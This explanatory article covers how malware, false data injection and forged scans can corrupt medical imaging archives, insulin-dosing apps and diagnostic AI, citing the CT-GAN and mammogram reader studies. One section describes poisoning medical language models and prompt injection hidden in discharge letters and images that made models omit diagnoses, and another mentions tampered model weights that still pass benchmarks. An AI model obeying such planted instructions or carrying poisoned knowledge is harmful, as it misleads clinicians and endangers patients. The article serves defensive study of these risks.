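# Malware that alters the results of clinical AI and medical devices, and the lessons of hospital ransomware

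## How does a scan or reading get from a device to a clinician?

Clinicians base many of their decisions on data that machines collect, store and, increasingly, interpret. A connected device is a medical device, such as a CT scanner or a glucose sensor on a patient's arm, that exchanges data with other devices, hospital systems or the internet. A clinical AI system is software that uses a trained model to inform diagnosis or treatment, either alone or inside a medical device. Both depend on computers and networks, so both are vulnerable to malware, which is software written to do harm on a computer without its owner's consent.

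Ransomware, which hospitals know well, locks systems or data, often after stealing copies, so that the attacker can demand payment. A result-altering attack leaves the system running but makes it show a false image, reading or recommendation, which a clinician may act on. The damage it could do depends on the route that clinical data take and on how many people look at the data along the way.

### A chest CT, from order to record

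When a doctor orders a chest CT scan for a patient with a persistent cough, the order goes into the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main file on each patient, which holds notes, test results and prescriptions. The order then passes to the radiology information system, which manages the imaging department's bookings and reports. *Introduction to the DICOM Standard*, a page from the makers of the medical imaging toolkit DCMTK, describes how the scanner downloads an up-to-date worklist, including each patient's demographic details, from the hospital's information systems. The technologist who runs the scanner picks the patient from this list, normally without having to type in a name, and the patient's identity then travels with every image.

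The scanner turns an X-ray source around the chest, measures how much radiation gets through from each angle, and computes a stack of cross-sections, often several hundred. Each pixel holds a number for how strongly the tissue at that point absorbs X-rays, and the radiologist's screen and any AI tool work from those numbers.

The scanner saves images in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard format and protocol for medical images. A DICOM file contains the picture and a header, which records the patient's identity, the time of the scan, the scanner settings and the slice's position in the body. DICOM's *Key Concepts* also describes services, most of which send data over a network; one of them, Store, sends images from the scanner to the archive. The standard first appeared in 1993, and by DICOM's own account almost every radiology, cardiology imaging and radiotherapy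 device now uses it, with billions of images in clinical use. Because the standard is shared, one company's scanner can send images to another company's archive and a third company's viewer.

The archive, called the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), is the network and server that store scans and deliver them to viewers. *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)* (Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls it "nearly ubiquitous" in healthcare and describes it as the authoritative repository of image information. In practice, everyone who handles a scan after that treats the archive's copy as the original. The guide's list of what connects to the PACS includes the scanners, the radiology information system, the EHR, cloud storage, and the workstations on which staff view images or administer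 the PACS.

When a hospital uses AI on chest scans, the PACS or a routing program connected to it typically sends a copy of the images to the AI tool, which may run on a server in the hospital or in the vendor's cloud. The tool might look for lung nodules, small spots that occasionally turn out to be early cancer, or for clots in the arteries of the lung. It usually sends its results back to the PACS as a copy of a slice with the suspicious spot outlined, a list of measurements, or a flag that moves the scan up the reading queue. A flag can affect care even when the radiologist would have found the problem unaided, because it changes how soon the radiologist reads the scan.

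The radiologist then opens the scan in a viewer, a program that fetches the images from the PACS, and compares them with any earlier scans of the patient. The AI tool's marks may appear alongside the images. The radiologist dictates and signs a report, which goes into the EHR, where the doctor who ordered the scan reads it. Many doctors read only the report or glance at a few of the images. The report reduces several hundred cross-sections to a few paragraphs of text, and a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy has little reason to question the images themselves.

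### A glucose reading that becomes a dose

A home glucose reading takes a shorter route that involves fewer people. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for a person with diabetes. A sensor measures the patient's blood glucose about every five minutes and sends the value to a phone app, which displays and stores it. The reading then goes to a model in the cloud, which combines it with the patient's physiological characteristics to predict how much insulin the patient needs. The phone receives the predicted dose and either sends it to an insulin pump, which delivers the insulin, or shows it to the patient, who injects the insulin by hand.

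d-Nav, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, predicts insulin doses. It has one interface for the patient and another for the physician, according to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025). Patients can type in their readings, or d-Nav can receive them through the cloud from a linked meter or continuous glucose monitor. The difference matters for safety because a patient who types in a reading has at least looked at it.

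A radiologist reads the chest CT and may notice that something is wrong. But a glucose reading can reach an insulin pump within minutes without a clinician seeing it first. Mitra and colleagues point out that patients mostly use such devices without continuous medical supervision. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause seizures, unconsciousness or death.

The model in the cloud may work perfectly and still recommend a dangerous dose if it receives a wrong number. Security researchers call it false data injection when someone deliberately feeds a system false input to make it give a wrong output. Ordinary faults already show how much depends on the input. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse events involving AI-enabled devices that were reported to the FDA. Over 80% of those events were problems in acquiring data, where the device captured either no data or erroneous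 data. The reports cover problems that occurred in use and provide little evidence of how often anyone attacks a device.

Some programs that set a dose are not clinical AI systems. Several pumps on the US market adjust insulin automatically from a sensor's readings, but Mitra and colleagues noted in 2025 that their algorithms did not yet use machine learning. A false reading could lead to a wrong dose with either kind of algorithm.

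### How many AI-enabled devices are there?

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale in the United States. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives a total of 1,614 devices after the September 2026 update. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them (76%), followed by cardiovascular devices with 154 and neurology with 76. A consultancy's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), gives the same total and dates the most recent decision on the list to 29 June 2026. Lower figures, such as the roughly 1,450 in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, are from before the list grew to its current size. The list includes 18 devices authorised in 2016 and 335 authorised in 2025.

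The number of devices on the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page is a reasonable but inexact guide to scale. The agency cautions that the list is not comprehensive, because staff identify devices mainly by AI-related terms in the public summary of each authorisation, or by the device's classification. A product whose summary never mentions AI can therefore be missing. The list also counts authorised products, not installations, so one entry may represent a tool used in hundreds of hospitals or one that hardly anyone bought.

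According to Mesko, none of the listed devices uses generative AI. The typical entry is a program with a narrow job, such as finding a particular abnormality in a particular type of scan. Much of the research on result-altering attacks concerns images because radiology devices make up so much of the list. For the same reason, that research often discusses the PACS, from which many of these programs get their input.

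### What malware can damage

Security specialists classify the harm an attack does to data under three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* (Wasserman and Wasserman, 2022), a review for readers outside the field, describes each type of attack as aiming to compromise one of them. Real attacks often compromise more than one. For example, ransomware that steals patient files before locking them damages both confidentiality and availability.

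Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data. It can fail without malware. The HIPAA Guide's *NIST Releases Final Guidance on Securing the Picture Archiving and Communication System* reports that in 2019 the news organisation ProPublica identified 187 unprotected PACS servers in the United States, which held the health information of about 5 million patients. A wider search by the security firm CyberAngel in 2020 found 2,140 unprotected servers worldwide, holding 45 million medical images. Neither search showed that criminals had taken the exposed data. Wasserman and Wasserman do describe a theft, in Singapore in 2018, of medical information on 1.5 million patients, including the Prime Minister.

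Availability means that staff can use systems and data when they need them. In 2014 attackers flooded Boston Children's Hospital with network traffic and knocked it off the internet for more than two weeks, according to Wasserman and Wasserman. The hospital lost access to resources it needed for patient care, and the damage came to $300,000. Ransomware also cuts off access to systems and data, and in 2016 Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center in Los Angeles paid $17,000 to get its data back.

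Data have integrity when they are complete and nobody has changed them without authority. Suppose that a patient's true glucose is 60 milligrams per decilitre, which is too low, and that malware on the phone changes it to 260 before the dosing software receives it. The software would recommend insulin to a person who urgently needs sugar. Researchers have shown that attackers can tamper with treatment devices. Wasserman and Wasserman mention a researcher who remotely took control of insulin pumps and manipulated them in 2011, as a demonstration rather than an attack on a patient.

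A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. News reports often don't distinguish between vulnerabilities, demonstrations and real incidents, which makes the danger hard to judge. A flaw in a pump's software is a reason to fix the pump, but it is not evidence that the pump has ever given a wrong dose.

### Why hospital equipment ages badly

Some medical devices run on software that its maker no longer supports. Mitra and colleagues give the example of IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The version they studied, which they date to 2022, gets its photographs from a Topcon camera that comes with a computer running Windows 7. Microsoft ended general support for Windows 7 in January 2020. When a company ends support, it normally stops issuing security fixes, so flaws discovered later tend to remain unfixed.

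Long service lives make this hard to avoid. A CT scanner is a large purchase, and hospitals commonly keep one for ten years or more, as long as it produces good images. Support for its operating system often ends sooner. Windows 7 came out in 2009, and a hospital that bought a scanner running it in 2015 would have had about five years of general support on a machine it expected to use for at least twice as long. Updating a scanner is also harder than updating an office laptop. The manufacturer has to check that the change does not affect how the machine measures or displays anything, and the hospital has to take the scanner out of use while patients are waiting for it. An old scanner can therefore be a security risk on a network while still taking excellent images, and staff cannot detect the problem from its clinical performance.

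The number of suppliers is a separate difficulty. Hallajiyan and colleagues observe that in cars or industrial control, a single manufacturer typically designs the device and its cloud software and fits them together. Medical AI takes its input from equipment by many makers, and patients or healthcare providers, who lack security expertise, often make the final connections after the sale. One dosing app may accept several brands of glucose meter, each with its own flaws. Even without machine learning, Twiist, an automated insulin system that the FDA approved in 2025, combines a Deka pump, a control algorithm from Tidepool and a FreeStyle Libre sensor, according to Mitra and colleagues.

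Common standards let such parts exchange data but make no one responsible for the whole system. The current edition of the imaging standard, NEMA's *DICOM PS3.1 2026b* (2026), expressly leaves out what features to expect from a system that combines several conforming devices, and contains no procedure for testing whether a product conforms. A scanner, an archive and an AI tool may each follow DICOM even though nobody has examined how the three behave together.

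Mitra and colleagues cite a survey of 966 medical products from 117 vendors, which found 993 vulnerabilities. For 160 of these, a working attack was already public. About three quarters of the vulnerabilities (741) were in health IT applications, so a hospital that checked only its machines would miss most of them. According to an FBI notice cited in the same paper, about 53% of hospitals' connected medical and other networked devices had known critical vulnerabilities. An attacker would still have to reach the device, and many flaws would not let anyone change a reading.

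It is harder to find out how carefully manufacturers look for such problems before a product goes on sale. Mitra and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list, with data to April 2025. They judged that the summaries for over 65% of the devices either gave no information on how the maker had assessed security risks or described an inadequate method. No summary before 2014 mentioned a security assessment, though recent ones do so more often. These findings probably overstate the neglect because, according to the FDA, the summaries omit most of what a manufacturer may submit in an application. But a hospital choosing between products usually has little more to go on than the public documents and the vendor's answers.

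## Where can malware change what a device or diagnostic program reports?

Malware can falsify a clinical result by changing the data before they reach an intact program, or by changing the program itself or its output. Either can happen at several points between the patient and the record. The point of attack affects how many people see the false result and whether a true copy survives for comparison.

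### From the sensor to the archive

Malware on a glucose sensor, a heart monitor or the computer attached to a retinal camera could falsify a measurement before anything else receives it. The patient, the dosing program and the doctor would then all receive the same false value, and there might be no true copy anywhere. A second measurement with separate equipment is the most likely way to catch the error. Mitra and colleagues cite reports of an ordinary malfunction found this way, in which the Dario glucose system gave high readings that disagreed with other meters or with hospital measurements.

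*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) argues that an attacker can put false data into an AI device through the equipment that supplies its input, so securing the device alone is not enough.

Malware on a phone, router or server along the route could also replace a value or an image in transit. The receiving program and its users would see the false version, though the sending device would still have the original. If a glucose meter's own screen shows 120 and the phone shows 270, an attentive patient can spot the difference. But many continuous sensors have no screen, so their users can see only the phone's reading.

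Malware could also stop data from arriving, which can be harder to notice than a strange reading. Mitra and colleagues also cite a fault reported in 2019, in which a Bluetooth problem led a heart monitoring system to miss an abnormal rhythm.

Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended receiver can read them, and modern forms also let the receiver detect changes made on the way. It doesn't protect a reading that malware changed before the sending device encrypted it. DICOM supports encrypted connections, but hospitals rarely use them, according to *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026). The standard also makes user authentication optional, and many products come with it switched off.

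Malware could alter an archived scan's image to add or remove a sign of disease, as researchers have done with CT scans in an experiment. It could also change the scan's header to put a genuine scan under another patient's name or give it the wrong date. Deleting an earlier scan could make an old, harmless nodule look new.

A false image in the archive reaches the radiologist, the AI tool and the surgeon, because they all get their copies from there. If the AI tool and the radiologist both report a tumour, their agreement is not independent confirmation, because both used the same altered image. The original may still be on the scanner or in a backup. Otherwise, staff may discover the error when the scan doesn't fit earlier ones, a repeat scan looks different, or a biopsy finds no disease. A digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows whether a file has changed since someone signed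 it, could reveal the alteration sooner.

Some medical imaging systems accept connections from anyone on the internet. In January 2026 Yaben and colleagues scanned the internet for DICOM services, which include image archives and viewing workstations. After removing decoys and other false positives, they found 3,979 that used no encryption and required no login. Of these, 1,551 had known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit remotely. About half showed no sign of maintenance over five months.

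The researchers tested only whether each service would accept a connection and respond. For ethical reasons, they did not try to read or store images. They say services this open typically allow every DICOM operation, including Store, which an outsider could use to add a falsified scan. The findings are good evidence of a widespread vulnerability, but they do not show that anyone has altered a patient's images.

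There is less evidence about what intruders do. Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues (2026), in *DICOMHawk*, report that they ran a decoy archive at several locations for 424 days and recorded 67 attacks on its medical functions, from 15 internet addresses. This is a small number, but decoys may miss the most capable attackers. Yaben and colleagues, who used an older decoy, think skilled visitors probably recognised it and left.

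### The AI model, the viewer and the record

An AI model consists largely of weights, numbers learned in training and stored in a file. Malware could replace or edit that file, or change the settings that determine how the program uses it. A detection tool might then miss a disease in every patient or only in certain images, and the clinician would see a normal-looking result. With a chest CT, the scan itself would still be accurate, so a radiologist who reads it carefully might notice what the tool missed, but a patient who gets an insulin dose from d-Nav has no one to make that check.

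The altered file could also come from a supplier. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that an attacker who plants altered weights in an online repository could compromise a clinical AI system without accessing the hospital's network. Testing the model before use may not reveal the tampering, because an altered language model can score as well as the original on standard tests while containing false medical information, according to Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. They recommend that suppliers provide a verifiable record of a model's origin and later modifications.

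A model file can also carry malware into the computer that opens it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), a listing by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in MONAI, a widely used toolkit for medical imaging AI. In versions up to 1.5.0, loading a saved model with malicious content could run the attacker's code. Developers often download pre-trained models to save time and money, so they might open such a file during normal work. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) lists a patch dated 31 March 2026.

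Some defences against malicious model files mainly address data theft. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) lists malicious weights as a threat. Its defence is to isolate the system and block unauthorised outgoing traffic. This should make it much harder for a malicious file to send patient data to an attacker, but it would not stop an altered model from giving a radiologist a wrong answer.

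The viewer is the last program to handle a stored scan before the radiologist sees it. Malware on a workstation could display the wrong patient's images, change a measurement or hide the outline an AI tool drew around a nodule. Only people using that workstation would see the false display, and the archive would still be correct. A surgeon who opened the same scan elsewhere might notice the difference, but the radiologist might already have signed a report based on the false display.

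Hospitals increasingly show AI results and scans in one program. The platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) extends an existing web viewer, so clinicians review AI output in software they already know. Malware in the viewer could change both the scan and the AI result that a radiologist might use to check it.

Reports and laboratory results reach the EHR as text, commonly in the HL7 (Health Level Seven) format. Malware at this interface could change a number, attach a report to the wrong patient or remove the word "no" from "no sign of cancer". The doctor who ordered the test and anyone who later used the record would see the false version. The imaging department or laboratory would normally still have its own copy. A phone call about an urgent finding or symptoms that don't fit the report might expose the mismatch.

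Data also travel to the scanner, and a false entry in its worklist could put the wrong name on an otherwise correct scan. The technologist can catch this by asking patients for their name and date of birth.

Some language models can write to the patient's record directly, which makes a check just before the record changes more important. Goh and colleagues give the example of a program that drafts discharge instructions and medication changes. They recommend requiring a clinician's approval before the program updates the medication list. The clinician can catch a wrong drug or dose, but only if the approval screen shows correct information.

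### A wrong dose from a program that works

False data injection changes only the input, so testing the program would find nothing wrong. A simplified insulin calculation shows how a false reading leads to a wrong dose.

Suppose that a program calculates a correction dose, the extra insulin needed to bring high blood glucose down to a target:

correction dose = (reading − target) ÷ correction factor

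The correction factor is the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. Suppose the target is 100 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and the factor is 50. A true reading of 120 gives (120 − 100) ÷ 50, or 0.4 units. If malware changes the reading to 270, the program calculates (270 − 100) ÷ 50, or 3.4 units. The calculation is still correct, because 3.4 units is the right answer for a patient whose glucose is 270.

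This patient's glucose is actually 120. By the program's rule, 3.4 units of insulin should lower it by 170, which would put it below zero. Glucose would not fall that far, because the rule is only an approximation and the body resists a steep fall, but the patient could become dangerously ill.

The malware added 150 to the reading, which produced 150 ÷ 50, or 3, extra units of insulin. Each unit lowers glucose by 50, so the extra insulin lowers it by 150. In this simple model, the correction factor cancels out, so the extra insulin lowers the patient's true glucose by the same amount the malware added to the reading.

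A cap on the largest permitted dose might not prevent this, because 3.4 units is an ordinary amount for many people with diabetes. Comparing the reading with the previous one could work better. If the sensor reported 120 five minutes earlier, a reading of 270 would be a faster rise than glucose normally shows, and the program could prompt for a finger-prick test before recommending a dose. Real dosing programs use more information than this formula. d-Nav, for example, uses the patient's glucose history, meals and sleep, but those data can be false too.

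### What public reports say about false inputs

Mitra and colleagues searched public databases of adverse events, recalls and vulnerabilities for evidence of such problems. They found over 1,460 adverse events reported to the FDA for AI-enabled devices between 2015 and 2024. About 92% of the reports described malfunctions and 7.8% described injuries. Roughly 61% of the reported problems involved poor-quality or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negative results. Poor image quality was the most common problem, with 421 reports, and 73 reports concerned high readings.

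A dosing program responds to a false reading the same way whether a faulty sensor or malware produced it, so these reports are useful for thinking about attacks even though they are not evidence of any. Some products have also been recalled over security flaws.

The researchers had also reviewed 15 AI-enabled devices by hand, looking for known attacks on each type of model and for weaknesses in the equipment around it. They judged 11 of the 15 to be susceptible to false data injection. Possible entry points included the PACS server for MammoScreen, which looks for breast cancer; portable ECG monitors for the CardioLogs heart rhythm software; and the endoscope's camera for GI Genius, which looks for lesions in the bowel.

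The figure of 11 out of 15 needs some caution because the review identified plausible routes from public information and did not attack the products. Manufacturers often keep their methods confidential, so the researchers had to guess the machine learning technique in about half of the devices, and an attack that works on one kind of model may not work on another. The entry points are less doubtful than the attacks on the models, and with a dosing program, an attacker may need only a false number.

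### Working back from a harm to its causes

A list of vulnerabilities doesn't tell a manufacturer which ones could hurt a patient. System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) starts from the harm instead. Analysts first draw a map of the system, showing its parts, the readings that pass between them and the actions that each part can take. Then, as Hallajiyan and colleagues describe it, they work through five steps. For an insulin system these might go as follows:

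1. Identify the losses that nobody can accept, such as the patient's death.
2. Identify the hazards that could lead to them, such as dangerously low blood glucose.
3. Identify the actions through which the system affects the patient. Here the main one is delivering insulin.
4. Work out when that action becomes unsafe. A dose is unsafe if it is larger than the patient needs, which can happen when the program receives a reading that is too high.
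5. Set constraints that prevent this. For example, the program might have to confirm that a reading came unchanged from the patient's own sensor.

Mitra and colleagues applied this reasoning to d-Nav. They took low blood glucose as the hazard and excess insulin as its cause, and traced the excess to false readings on the connection between the meter and the cloud. The method examines the connections as well as the parts because a patient can come to harm even when each part works as its maker intended.

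Device makers can usually complete the first three steps from their knowledge of the product, but the last two also need security expertise. Hallajiyan and colleagues built a tool, SAMD, that automates part of that work. It uses a map of the system and its documents to identify the technologies in each part, then searches a public database for their known vulnerabilities. A language model then selects the vulnerabilities that could let someone inject false data and describes how each might lead to harm.

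The researchers tried SAMD on five FDA-cleared devices. Two were d-Nav and the retinal screening system IDx-DR. The others measure bone density from CT scans, assess embryos for fertility treatment, and estimate pulse and breathing from video. SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents and retrieved 165 vulnerabilities. It selected 57 as relevant to false data injection, and the researchers confirmed 36 of those (63%) by hand. IDx-DR accounted for 17 of the 36, and 14 of the 36 had no patch yet. The researchers also checked 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities that SAMD had rejected and found none that it had rejected wrongly.

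For IDx-DR, the tool took about three minutes, compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand. But more than a third of the flaws it selected were irrelevant, so a specialist still has to check its output. Its searches retrieved at most the ten most recent vulnerabilities for each technology, and manufacturers' public documents leave out some technologies, so the 36 confirmed flaws are not a full count for the five devices.

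Hallajiyan and colleagues report that SAMD's attack scenarios were 95.3% accurate. That figure is an average across five devices, of which four scored 100% and IDx-DR scored 76.5%. IDx-DR had by far the most scenarios, so counting each scenario equally lowers the accuracy to 89% (32 of 36). Two other language models graded the scenarios on whether the steps fitted the system and the vulnerability. Nobody carried out the attacks on the devices. SAMD's results are best read as a list of possibilities for a manufacturer to investigate, and the researchers recommend a final human review.

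### Poisoned training data and hidden instructions

An AI system can also give harmful results when no malware is present. In data poisoning, someone plants false examples in a model's training data, and the model carries the errors wherever it is installed. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on standard medical tests. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in text or images that a language model reads while in use, and the model may follow them as though they came from the user. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, hid instructions in hospital discharge letters and medical images that made a model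 leave out diagnoses. Two physicians who reviewed a sample of the answers flagged almost none of these omissions. The injected text can also read like an ordinary clinical note. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, found that adding one false passage to a case changed the decision in up to 61% of the cases that the system had answered correctly. Checking each clinical judgment in the record against the patient's symptoms and test results cut this to between 4% and 7%. An attacker could use malware to plant poisoned data or hidden instructions, but anyone with permission to add to the training data or the record could do so without it, and a scan for malicious software would then find nothing.

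## Can altered scans deceive radiologists and diagnostic AI?

A forged scan affects a patient's care only if the people and programs that read it accept it as genuine. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), from Ben-Gurion University and Soroka University Medical Center in Israel, tested this with lung cancer. They altered CT scans and gave them to radiologists and a cancer screening program. They say earlier researchers had studied how to detect forged medical images, but none had focused on the attack itself.

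### The CT-GAN experiment

The researchers used a generative model, a program that learns from real images and produces new ones, to add nodules to scans of healthy lungs and remove them from scans of patients with cancer. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, then read 100 scans, 70 of them altered. They diagnosed the first 80 without knowing that the experiment involved forgery. The researchers then explained the attack and asked them to look for signs of it in the last 20. A lung cancer screening model that the researchers called state of the art also diagnosed the scans.

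The table shows how often an altered scan led to the diagnosis the forger wanted.

| Reader | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, before the warning | 89 of 90 readings (99%) | 81 of 90 readings (90%) |
| Radiologists, after the warning | 60% of readings | 87% of readings |
| Screening model | 30 of 30 scans | 26 of 30 scans |

Each set of 90 readings comes from three radiologists reading the same 30 scans. Adding cancer failed once, when a radiologist overlooked the fake nodule, which Mirsky and colleagues attributed to human error. Removing cancer failed more often. In one scan, the removal left the tissue so grainy that a radiologist diagnosed a hazy type of tumour in the same place.

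Some of the paper's summary figures don't match these counts. The introduction gives 94% for removed cancers, although 81 of 90 is 90%. A version of the conclusion written before the evaluation was finished gives 96%. According to the text, the screening model was wrong about every altered patient, but the results table shows that it was wrong about 26 of the 30 whose cancer the researchers had removed. The attack worked most of the time by any of these figures, but the counts are safer to quote.

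The screening model was working correctly when it reported the fake cancers, because a program that looks for growths of a certain shape and density should report any that appear in the image.

### What a warning changed

Only ten of the 20 scans in the second trial were altered, five to add cancers and five to remove them. With three readers, 60% is 9 of 15 readings and 87% is 13 of 15, so one different answer would have changed either figure by almost seven percentage points. The warning seems to have helped with added cancers but made little difference to removed ones. This is plausible because a radiologist can examine a suspicious nodule for flaws, whereas removing a nodule leaves only ordinary-looking lung.

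Radiologists who are alert to tampering may also mistake genuine scans for fakes. In a separate test, the researchers tried a cruder forgery, in which a program pasted real nodules into healthy scans. One of the radiologists, who knew about the attack, examined ten of these scans and ten scans of patients with genuine cancer. The radiologist caught all ten forgeries, which often had visible flaws such as cut-off airways or mismatched grain, but also labelled three of the ten genuine scans as fake. In a clinic, dismissing a real tumour as a forgery could delay treatment.

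Reading the 20 scans took about two hours, or six minutes each, and a busy department might not have that much time to check for tampering as well as make a diagnosis. Mirsky and colleagues also suspect that many radiologists would not report a suspicion even if they had been warned. The radiologists in the study had little confidence in their own answers, and people who expect to be wrong may not speak up.

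### The test in a working hospital

To find out whether an outsider could get access to scans in the first place, the researchers tested a hospital's radiology department with its full permission. They intercepted scans on their way from a CT scanner to the archive, using a medical dummy so that no patient was at risk. They also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members and doctors within ten minutes.

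The dummy's scan crossed the network in readable form, even on a connection that should have encrypted it. The researchers reported the flaws to the hospital and its PACS supplier, which had over 2,000 installations. The supplier told them that its hospitals did not enable encryption because "it is not common practice". The researchers recommended encryption and digital signatures, among other defences.

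Mirsky and colleagues write in their abstract that they "intercepted and manipulated" scans in the hospital, but their description of the test covers only the interception. The radiologists in the reader trials worked with scans from a public dataset. The study therefore showed the interception and the deception of radiologists separately, and the hospital test is best understood as evidence that one department was vulnerable in 2019.

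### How far the CT results apply

Three readers is a very small sample, but Mirsky and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the three agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). High agreement makes it unlikely that one careless reader produced the result. It is weaker evidence about radiologists elsewhere, especially specialists with 20 years' experience of chest scans.

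The experiment also covered only lung cancer. Lung nodules are relatively easy to forge because many are compact and stand out against dark, air-filled lung. The researchers showed examples of brain tumours added to MRI scans, but did not test radiologists on them. The generative model was also trained on scans from the same public collection as the test scans, so its forgeries might look less convincing in a hospital whose scanners produce images with a different grain.

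The radiologists had only the scan, which is the most important difference from ordinary practice. In a hospital, earlier scans, the doctor's notes or a biopsy might contradict a forged image. These checks work much better against added disease than removed disease. Doctors don't order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks clear, so the error could last until symptoms appear or the next scan shows the tumour. An earlier scan that showed the tumour would help, but many patients have no earlier scan.

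Mirsky and colleagues argue that a fake cancer can harm a patient even if doctors later rule it out, because the patient would face repeated follow-up scans and uncertainty until then. This seems right, but it is a different harm from unnecessary surgery, and the experiment measured neither.

The AI result is the hardest to apply today because it covers only one model, from 2019 or earlier. Newer models might find real cancers more accurately, but that alone would not stop altered scans from deceiving them. A good detector should report a fake nodule more reliably the more closely it resembles a real one.

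### Fake mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) also tested a diagnostic model in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, using 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. They trained the model to tell cancer from healthy or benign images, and used generative models to add signs of cancer to healthy images or remove them from images of cancer.

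The researchers counted only images that the diagnostic model had classified correctly before the alteration, so that its ordinary mistakes would not inflate the result. The model misclassified the altered versions of 251 of these 363 images (69.1%). It missed the cancer in 42 of the 44 images from which the researchers had removed it, and reported cancer in 209 of the 319 to which they had added it. The overall rate is close to the rate for added cancers because they made up most of the sample. Giving the two types equal weight would raise it to about 80%.

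The model had recognised only 44 of the 74 genuine cancer images in the test set, so it was already biased towards negative results, which may partly explain why the removals worked so well. Zhou and colleagues built it for the experiment, and they caution that their findings are specific to it. Together, the lung and breast results are good evidence that a convincing change to the anatomy will usually deceive a diagnostic model, but they don't show how often the products that hospitals have bought would fail.

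Zhou and colleagues contrast this kind of forgery with a better-known attack on image-reading AI, in which someone adds noise too faint for people to see. The noise may make a model report cancer, but a radiologist still sees healthy tissue and can notice the contradiction. When the forger changes how the tissue looks in the scan, the image matches the model's answer.

The team then showed five breast imaging radiologists 436 mammograms, half of them fake, and asked them to label each one real, fake or uncertain. Unlike the CT radiologists, they did not have to make a diagnosis. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images with the differences marked, then judged 440 new images.

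| Years in breast imaging | Fakes caught before training | Fakes caught after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Experience did not predict how well the radiologists spotted fakes. Before training, the radiologist with 14 years' experience caught the fewest, and one with seven years caught the most. Training clearly improved only one reader, who had 12 years' experience. The reader with 13 years' experience caught more fakes after training but also rejected about half of the real images, which suggests the gain came more from suspicion than from better judgement. The newest radiologist got worse at finding fakes.

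All five worked with images much smaller than a normal mammogram, because the generative models of the time became unstable at full size. Image size can matter a great deal. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can an AI algorithm fool radiologists?* describes an earlier experiment in which three radiologists read 30 altered and 30 original breast images. At very low resolution, the alterations did not affect their overall performance. One radiologist found fewer cancers, but the difference could have been due to chance.

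### Can radiologists recognise an AI-generated image?

By 2026, people could make a plausible X-ray without a purpose-built model. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues (2026) tested images from ChatGPT, a general chatbot, and from RoentGen, a free chest X-ray model from Stanford researchers. According to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*, the study involved 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries, which makes it much broader than the CT experiment. They reviewed 264 images, half of them synthetic.

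Tordjman and colleagues found that only seven of 17 radiologists (41%) noticed without prompting that some images were AI-generated when they did not know what the study was about. Once they knew, they told real images from synthetic ones with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 41% figure is more relevant to an attack, because a radiologist on an ordinary shift has no reason to expect a forgery.

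In two studies of brain MRI, participants were even less able to tell real images from fake ones, though the researchers had generated the fakes for a medical purpose. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025), 16 radiologists each rated 180 images on a five-point scale from likely fake to real, and gave the real images only slightly higher scores than the AI-generated ones. The generative methods in that study help to find disease by producing a healthy-looking version of a brain for comparison, which is also the kind of image a forger would need to hide a lesion. One method's images looked about as healthy to the radiologists as the real ones.

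The other study, *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), concerned tumours of the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain. Two experienced neuroradiologists sorted real from synthetic images with accuracies of 49% and 52%, about the same as chance. They tended to judge images real and identified only about a fifth of the synthetic ones.

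These results don't directly measure missed diagnoses, because the radiologists were judging where an image came from. A radiologist could miss that an X-ray is synthetic and still correctly describe what it shows. The narrative review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* also treats authenticating an image and interpreting it as separate problems. However, a patient whose scan was forged would still get a wrong diagnosis if the radiologist described the forged image correctly.

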